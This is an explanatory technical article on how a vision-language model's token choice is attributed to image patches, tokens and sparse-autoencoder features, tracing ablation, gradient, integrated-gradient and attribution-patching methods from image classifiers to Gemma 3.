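# Attributing a model's choice of token to image patches and latent features by linear approximation

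## What is being measured: tokens, image patches, features and logit differences

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and some text and writes text in reply, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a photograph and the words "This is a picture of a", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen from those with high scores. Attribution is the attempt to divide the credit for one such choice among regions of the picture, words of the prompt, and quantities that the network computes along the way.

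The most direct way to test whether a region of the image mattered is to remove it, run the model again and compare the scores. This is slow when there are thousands of patches and features to test, so researchers often estimate the effect of every removal at once from a gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in each one. The estimates would be exact if the network were linear. Because it isn't, the method's usefulness depends on how closely they match the effects of real removals.

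### From picture to logits

Gemma 3 4B is a convenient example because Google DeepMind has published its weights and several attribution studies use it. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model first resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The model divides the resized picture into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, 4,096 in all, each measuring 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder called SigLIP, with about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector. Average pooling then merges neighbouring vectors into a 16 by 16 grid. Finally, the connector, which in this model is a plain linear projection, converts each of these 256 vectors into an image token, a vector of 2,560 numbers. The image tokens sit in the prompt beside the text tokens, which are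 vectors of the same width.

Each image token corresponds only loosely to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, because attention inside the encoder moves information between patches before the pooling. A token can therefore carry information from the far side of the picture, and deleting it is a different experiment from painting over the pixels beneath it. To work out what part of an image each token represented, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, had to follow the encoder's attention back through its last layers and draw a map for each of the 256 tokens.

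The language model has 34 layers. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes that vector twice: an attention sublayer brings in information from other positions, and an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both work by addition:

$$x \leftarrow x + N_{\text{post}}\big(f(N_{\text{pre}}(x))\big)$$

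Here $f$ is the sublayer and the two $N$s are normalisations that rescale a vector to a standard size. The last layer's output is the token's starting vector plus 68 updates. To choose the next token, the model normalises this output at the last position of the prompt once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each of the 262,208 entries in the vocabulary. Each row's product with the vector is a logit, the raw score of one candidate token.

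Each image token in Gemma 3 can attend to all the other tokens of the same picture, but attention otherwise runs only from later positions to earlier ones. When the question follows the picture, as it usually does, no information passes from the question to the image tokens, so their vectors are the same whether the user asks about the breed of the dog or the colour of the sofa. If a patch matters for one question and not for the other, the difference arises at the text positions, where the model attends to the image tokens.

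Other models convert images into tokens differently. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes patches of 16 by 16 pixels, pooled three by three. The number of image tokens depends on the picture and on a chosen budget. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) notes that Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder and feeds pixel patches to the language model.

### Why the score compares two tokens

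The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a target token $t$ and a comparison token $c$, the two denominators are the same and cancel in the ratio, which leaves

$$D = z_t - z_c = \ln\frac{p_t}{p_c}$$

If the logits are 6 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", the logit difference is 2, and "dog" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "cat", whatever the other 262,206 logits are. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an image classifier. For a photograph containing both a dog and a cat, the logit was 8.14 for basenji, the highest-scoring dog class, and 7.59 for Siamese cat. The difference of 0.55 means odds of about 1.7 to 1 in favor of basenji.

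A single logit is a poor target for attribution because its zero point is arbitrary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 1 to every logit leaves the output unchanged. Taking the difference between two tokens' logits removes this shared shift. It also removes influences that raise both logits equally without affecting other tokens, such as the parts of the prompt that make the next word a noun.

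Probability avoids the arbitrary zero, but the same change in a logit can change it by very different amounts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the model's state beforehand. The logit difference suits the additive residual stream much better. Apart from the final normalisation, it is the projection of the last vector onto a fixed direction (the target's row of the output matrix minus the comparison token's row), so each of the 68 updates adds its own amount to the difference. The choice of measure alters results in practice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda replaced MLP outputs in the language model GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and compared how heavily the effects fell on the last token of the subject's name. For the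 same interventions, their ratio for this was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference.

The choice of comparison token also determines what the attribution explains. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example that "because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed the same effect in GPT-2 with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and the continuation "barking". Ordinary attribution methods tend to give most of the credit to the last word of the prompt, "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". The credit goes to "dog" when the comparison token is "crying", and to "stop" when it is "walking". Ferrando and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining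 How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, likewise score each input token by how much it adds to the logit difference.

For a picture of a dog, the attribution therefore depends on which tokens are compared. The muzzle may determine whether the model chooses "dog" over "cat" but have no effect on whether it chooses "dog" over "puppy".

A logit difference can shrink because the target's logit fell, because the comparison token's logit rose, or because damage pushed the model towards giving every token the same score. The difference alone doesn't show which happened, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

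### Latent features: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Patches and words are easier for a person to interpret than the 2,560 numbers in a residual-stream vector. Single neurons are also hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for latent features, which are directions in the space of activations (the values the network computes on a given input) that often match one recognisable concept.

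The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it in two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the first step the encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. In the second, the decoder adds up the directions of the surviving features, each multiplied by its strength. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while holding down the number of active features. The match is never perfect, so the full account of an activation is

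$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The error matters for attribution. It is part of what the network really computed, and it can carry some of the credit without having any name.

McDougall and colleagues released such dictionaries for all sizes of Gemma 3. Each dictionary has between about 16,000 and a million features and was trained with a target of 10 to 150 active features per token. The training data contained only text, so it is unclear how well these features describe image tokens.

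A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide, sparsely active network to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore describes what a layer does to a vector, whereas an SAE describes what the vector contains at one place in the model. Yang and colleagues keep the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output as a separate error term in the attribution.

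Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs and transcoders on every layer of Gemma 3 4B, using data that included images. Each had 40,960 features per layer, with 64 active at a time. On average, both left about 5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. This error is small at one layer, but a model that replaces all 34 MLPs with transcoders has an error like this at every layer.

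### Ablation and contribution

To ablate an item is to set it to a replacement value and run the model again. The item can be a patch, an image or text token, an activation or a single feature. Its contribution is the logit difference on the original run minus the logit difference after the ablation:

$$C_i = D_{\text{original}} - D_{i\ \text{ablated}}$$

A positive contribution means that removing the item narrowed the gap, so the item supported the target. A negative contribution means that the item favoured the comparison token. Yin and Neubig's "contrastive erasure" is the same quantity, written as the drop in the target's score minus the drop in the comparison token's score.

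This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice of comparison token affects the result. A photograph shows a grown dog beside a shoe, and the prompt ends with the word "a".

| Run | dog | cat | puppy | Contribution, dog against cat | Contribution, dog against puppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | | |
| Muzzle ablated | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Shoe ablated | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
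| Word "a" ablated | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The muzzle distinguishes a dog from a cat but not from a puppy. The shoe shows the animal's scale, which helps only in telling a dog from a puppy. The word "a" makes any noun more likely, so its effect cancels out of both logit differences.

The replacement value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the item's value on a second, contrasting input. The last option is called activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, while a well-chosen second input changes one fact and keeps the rest the same. Choosing a replacement for an image patch is harder because even a grey square is visual content. Arora and colleagues filled each patch of their dog-and-cat photograph with its own mean colour, and checked that the classifier then scored the two animals within 0.01 of each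 other.

Contributions measured one at a time don't always add up to the total. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with AND and OR gates. If the output needs both A and B, removing either one destroys it, so each gets full credit. If either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. A picture of two dogs may well behave like the OR gate, with the model still outputting "dog" when one of them is covered.

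### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

A heat map that highlights the dog's face can look right even if the model relied on the lead or the grass. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible when it convinces people, and faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the explanation attached to it.

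A test of faithfulness can easily measure plausibility instead. Yin and Neubig checked their explanations against the words that, by the rules of grammar, should decide between two forms, such as "teenagers" for "themselves" over "herself". The contrastive explanations agreed with those words better than the ordinary ones did, in both GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo. This is good evidence of faithfulness only as far as the models follow the grammar. If a model chose "themselves" for some other reason, a faithful explanation would score badly.

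Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and hold an explanation up against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that researchers rely on proxies instead, that these rest on different assumptions, and that the verdicts can vary with the task and the model. For attribution scores the natural proxy is intervention: scores are faithful to the extent that they match what happens when someone really removes or keeps the items. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, apply it to rankings of image and text tokens. Removing the highest-ranked tokens first should make the likelihood of the model's response fall fast. Arora and colleagues keep the $k$ highest-ranked items, replace all the others and compute

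$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{D_k - D_0}{D_{\text{all}} - D_0}$$

where $D_k$ is the logit difference with $k$ items kept, $D_0$ the value with none and $D_{\text{all}}$ the value on the original run. They average this ratio over many examples. The scale runs from 0, with everything replaced, to 1 for the untouched input, and it can pass 1, because dropping items that favour the comparison token widens the gap beyond the original.

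A sound test should also find no effect where none exists. Damianos and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" alongside unrelated photographs, then ablated the image patches that their method ranked highest. The probability of the answer barely changed. This control is useful, but measuring the logit difference would have made it stricter. If the model is already almost certain of "50", the probability of "50" can stay near 1 while its logit lead over the runner-up shrinks considerably.

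### What exhaustive ablation costs

Measuring each contribution by ablation takes a separate run of the model. Ablating each of the 256 image tokens at the input to each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B takes 256 × 34 = 8,704 runs for a single token of an answer about one picture. Reusing the stored results of the layers before each ablation saves about half the computation. Gemma 3 can also cut a large or oddly shaped picture into several crops and encode each one separately, which multiplies the image tokens and therefore the runs.

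Features raise the count much further. With 64 active features at each image token and layer, as in the dictionaries of Damianos and colleagues, there are 557,056 features to ablate, not counting those at text tokens. All these figures cover single removals only. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account, which allows for items that can substitute for each other or have an effect only in combination, would need a run for every subset of the items. For the 256 image tokens at a single layer, that is $2^{256}$ runs, or about $10^{77}$. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however many items there are to score.

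## Gradient explanations of image classifiers, 2013 to 2021

Researchers tried both approaches, removing parts of the input and taking a gradient, on image classifiers long before they applied them to vision-language models. An image classifier computes one logit for each class on a fixed list, so a class takes the place of the target token. Most classifiers of the period were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the picture in each layer. The layers are separated by a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The ReLU's gradient is 0 for negative inputs, which causes many of the errors of gradient methods.

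### Occlusion and saliency maps

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They covered one part of the picture after another with a grey square, ran the network each time and recorded the probability of the correct class. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel, so strong activity is a poor guide to how much a feature contributes.

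Occlusion is a form of ablation that replaces a square of the image with grey, so it measures contributions directly, but the result depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and chooses 35 by 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Occlusion remained in wide use despite the computation it requires, and *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) extends it to video with masks that cover stretches of time as well as regions of the frame.

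Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the many runs with one backward pass. Near a particular picture $I_0$, they approximated the logit $S_c$ of class $c$ by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Their saliency map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute value of $w$ among the three colour channels. High values mark the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. To test whether these pixels lay on the object, they grew a region from the most salient ones and drew a box around it. This method had a 46.4% error rate in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions. The gradient clearly contains information about where the object is. Agreement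 with boxes drawn by people is evidence that the map is plausible, but the network may also have used the background.

### Gradient times input and relevance propagation

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an input, which can differ from how much the input contributes to the score. For the score $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.01$ and $x_2 = 1$, the gradients are 2 and 0.1, so the first input looks twenty times as important. But setting the first input to zero lowers the score by 0.02, while setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.1, so the second contributes five times as much.

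Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the simple remedy of multiplying the gradient by the input. The product is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if the input were zero. With a general replacement value $x_i'$, the estimate for any output $F$ is

$$\hat C_i = (x_i - x_i')\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x}$$

This is linear attribution, and $F$ can also be a logit difference. The score of a patch is the sum of these products over its pixels and colour channels. Shrikumar and colleagues also moved towards contrastive explanations by subtracting the average weight across all classes from each class's output weights, which in effect compares the target with the average class.

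The gradient-times-input estimate is exact for a linear function but can be badly wrong near a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, which computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, so removing the input can lower the output by at most 0.1. The estimate is 10.1, about a hundred times too large. Just below the threshold, the estimate drops to 0.

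Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, approaches the problem from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score and pass it back through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer so that the total stays the same. In the basic rule, neuron $i$ receives from neuron $k$ in the next layer the amount

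$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight between them. A neuron that supplied 30% of the input to $k$ inherits 30% of its relevance.

Bach and colleagues warn that preserving the total doesn't make the individual scores meaningful. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives them 1.5 and 0.5, so the second input gets credit for a score that it lowered. The rule above avoids this mistake. However, Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that in ReLU networks it reduces to gradient times input if the bias terms are included and a small constant for numerical stability is left out. It then has the same errors at thresholds as gradient times input.

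Their own method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on both the actual input and a reference input. At each nonlinearity, it replaces the gradient with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, this gives the correct 0.1. DeepLIFT's weakness is that it can score the same inputs differently in two networks that compute the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example. With inputs of 3 and 1 and a reference of zero, both networks output 1, but DeepLIFT's basic rules give the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Researchers nevertheless kept using propagation rules and later adapted them to transformers.

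### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient and changed where it is taken. They move in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and average the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For photographs, the baseline was a black image, so the path ran through steadily brighter copies of the photograph. In practice, a sum approximates the integral. It usually came within 5% of the true value with 20 to 300 gradient computations, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

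The main attraction of the method is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the rate at which $F$ changes with $\alpha$ is the sum over all inputs of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the gradient. Integrating that rate over the path gives the total change in $F$. The equation also provides a check on the numerical approximation. If the computed sum differs from the total change, it needs more steps.

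A toy model of two patches with the same evidence shows what this adds. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of the evidence in each patch, and let the model's score be

$$m = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

This score behaves like the OR gate described earlier, and it is the same function that Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate saturation in 2017. When both strengths are 1, their sum is 2, which is past the point where the score stops rising, so the gradient is 0 for each patch. Removing either patch alone leaves the score at $\min(0 + 1, 1) = 1$, but removing both lowers it to 0.

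Integrated gradients starts at (0, 0) and raises both strengths together. Up to $\alpha = 0.5$ the sum is below 1 and each gradient is 1. Beyond that point both gradients are 0. The average is therefore

$$\int_0^{0.5} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

Each patch gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1. Weaker evidence produces other combinations of agreement and error:

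| Strength of each patch | Removing one patch costs | Gradient times input, each | Integrated gradients, each | Removing both costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

At 0.4, the model is linear over the whole range, and the gradient, integrated gradients and the removal tests all agree. At 0.6, the gradient misses a real effect. At 1, the gradient perfectly predicts the effect of removing either patch alone, but integrated gradients does not. Whether the gradient or integrated gradients is more faithful depends on whether the test removes one patch or both.

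Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the credit either. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, although setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each input half. The researchers call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". In both this example and that of the two redundant patches, the total to be divided is 1, but the effects of removing each input alone add up to 2 for the minimum and 0 for the patches.

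Integrated gradients helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a design flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules, after they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. Later work proved that completeness and linearity together don't guarantee that scores predict a model's behaviour.

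The user still has to choose the baseline. Any pixel that matches it has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and so gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, a dog's black fur scores zero, however much the classifier depends on it. Researchers kept looking for better baselines well into the 2020s.

### Scoring positions and channels inside the network

A single pixel means little by itself. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, therefore applied the linear estimate to the hidden layers of GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier. Each hidden layer has a grid of positions, and at every position the same set of feature detectors, or channels. If $a_{p,k}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ and $g_{p,k}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to it, then

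$$\text{position } p:\ \sum_k a_{p,k}\,g_{p,k} \qquad\qquad \text{channel } k:\ \sum_p a_{p,k}\,g_{p,k}$$

The position score estimates the effect of setting the whole vector at one position to zero, and the channel score estimates the effect of setting one channel to zero at every position. Both come from the same table of products, added up by row or by column. A user could use these scores to see that a channel for floppy ears supported "labrador retriever", find where in the image it was active, and compare two classes to see why the model had chosen one over the other.

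This comes close to the later treatment of image tokens and latent features, where the tokens are also vectors at positions and the features are directions within those vectors. But for the position maps, the researchers altered the gradient of the pooling layers to suppress noise and checkerboard patterns, so those scores aren't the pure linear estimate. They also doubted attribution in general, because an output can depend on interactions that can't be captured by dividing up credit. They trusted it between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear, and found that scores for high-level features near the output were more consistent than scores for the input. They based that judgement on experience with the tool and did not systematically compare the scores with ablations.

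### Randomisation checks

By 2018 researchers had many ways to produce a convincing heat map but little evidence about which ones depended on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a minimal requirement that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

In their first test, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, working down from the output in 17 stages and comparing the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others as trained. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training set and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how pictures relate to labels, so its accuracy on new pictures is no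 better than chance. They ran this test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, a coarser map that weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation is a popular method that discards negative values during the backward pass and produces unusually crisp pictures. It failed because its maps stayed the same as the weights were randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

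For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, and even a gradient of pure noise multiplied by a picture of a bird still looks like a bird. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the sum of the scores.

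Later studies narrowed the conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes also depends on the task. Each picture in its experiments contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. When a picture has one object in the middle, a trained and a random network can produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

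The checks are still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies them to a classifier designed to score every patch. The checks can detect a method whose explanations don't depend on the model, but passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness. The plain gradient passes even though it gives 0 to both patches in the example above.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A more direct test is to remove the items that a map ranks highest. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) turned this into two measurements that became standard. The deletion curve plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed, starting with the most important. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and plots the probability as the sharp pixels are restored in the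 same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

Petsiuk and colleagues restored regions onto a blurred image to reduce the effect of each region's outline on the classifier. On a plain canvas, an oval piece of any picture may look like a balloon. For deletion, they used a constant colour because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Their own method, RISE, needs no gradient. It covers the picture with thousands of random masks, records the class probability for each, and gives every pixel the average probability over the masks that left it visible. Because the masks remove many regions at once, RISE can detect redundancy. In the two-patch example, with each patch visible half the time, each informative patch scores 1 because either one is enough to keep the class probability at 1. An irrelevant patch scores only 0.75 because a quarter of the masks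 hide both informative patches. Removing one patch at a time gives every patch a score of 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised the main objection to such tests in 2017, before RISE, against an earlier version. A photograph with many parts blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange and not because the evidence is gone. They could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a bad attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. Their own method still has some of this problem, because its path also passes through nearly black photographs.

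*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason, because the deletion curve begins at the original picture and insertion begins far from it. The choice matters, as the two measures can disagree. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives these average areas for ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
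|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |
| LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |

RISE has by far the best insertion score of these four methods and the worst deletion score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, insertion favours spread-out maps, while deletion favours sharp ones. Petsiuk and colleagues note that masking pixels independently can change a classifier's output out of proportion to what is hidden. A method that scores individual pixels may also do well on deletion partly because it scatters black dots over the picture.

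Both curves also depend only on how the scores rank the pixels. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the curves unchanged, so they can't show whether an estimated contribution of 0.5 is the right size.

### When patches became tokens

Vision transformers, which spread from 2020, treat each image patch as a token. A special classification token gathers information from the patches by attention, and the model computes its logits from that token. This made the patch a natural unit to score, and the attention weights already seemed to explain the model's output.

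The simplest way to use attention weights is attention rollout, which averages the attention heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the skip connection (the addition that forms the residual stream), and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that rollout produces the same map for every class, such as "dog" and "cat". Rollout also can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

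Their method brings in the class through LRP and the gradient. For each layer $b$ they compute

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}$$

Here $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance passed back to those weights. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the attention heads, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives a table of influence between tokens. The row for the classification token contains one score for each patch.

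Skip connections made the relevance step difficult. If a skip connection adds 101 and −100 to get 1, dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives 101 to one branch and −100 to the other. The scores still sum to 1, but each is far larger in magnitude, and this growth can compound because a transformer has such an addition after every sublayer. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two branches to keep their totals within bounds.

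They reported that it clearly outperformed existing methods in tests that removed parts of the picture and in tests that compared its maps with the outlines of objects. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) extended the approach to models that read both images and text, and a review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), still presents the original method as a remedy for rollout's noisy maps. The original method's scores rank the patches but aren't measured in logits. Because it discards negative values, a patch showing a cat's ears can get a low score in the map for "dog", but never a negative one.

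## Attribution patching: one gradient in place of thousands of ablations, from 2023

In language models, linear attribution came into use as a shortcut for activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a run on a second, contrasting input. Researchers use activation patching to find which layers, neurons or attention heads produce a particular answer. (Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and can read from different earlier tokens.) Attribution patching uses one gradient to estimate the effect of patching every part.

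### Activation patching between two sentences

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The logit difference between the correct name and the other name averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also gave substantial probability to words that were neither name.

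They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some respond to a repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two heads instead lower the correct name's logit.

For the contrasting input, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, pairs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence in which Mary gives the bag. The answer changes from "Mary" to "John". To measure the contribution of one head to the first answer, a researcher takes three steps:

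1. Run the model on the contrasting sentence and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the original sentence again with the stored output in place of the head's own, and record how far the logit difference falls.

Researchers also patch in the other direction, by restoring one original activation in the contrasting run. The usual measure is then the share of the gap that the activation recovers, as *Towards Best Practices* defines it:

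$$\frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{contrasting}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{contrasting}}}$$

A high share can be misleading when the two sentences mirror each other. If the logit difference is 3 on one and −3 on the other, an intervention that only removes the model's preference brings the difference to 0 and scores 50%, even though it supplies no information about the right name.

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, inserting a contrasting value tests whether the original activation is necessary, and restoring the original value tests whether it is sufficient. They illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word destroys the answer. When all the words are random, restoring the neuron brings the answer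 back, but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. If two components are redundant, corrupting only one leaves the answer intact, and restoring either one is enough to bring it back.

Nanda restored the residual stream in GPT-2 small one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the information that mattered was at the second subject, the only word that differs between the two sentences. Around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The experiment doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because both sentences call for one and the relevant activations hardly differ.

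Some researchers instead create the second input by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares this with swapping in similar words when GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With noise, the effect of the MLP layers peaked around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words. The paper recommends swapping words because noise can put the model in a state that no real sentence produces.

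### From thousands of runs to three passes

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022. The derivation starts by treating the logit difference as a function $m(a)$ of a single activation $a$, with the rest of the input to the computation fixed. Let $a$ be the activation's value on the original run and $a'$ its value on the contrasting run. A first-order Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

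$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

The contribution is $m(a) - m(a')$, so its estimate is

$$\hat C = (a - a')\cdot\nabla m(a)$$

Attribution patching applies linear attribution inside the network. When the activation is a vector, the dot product multiplies matching entries and sums the products.

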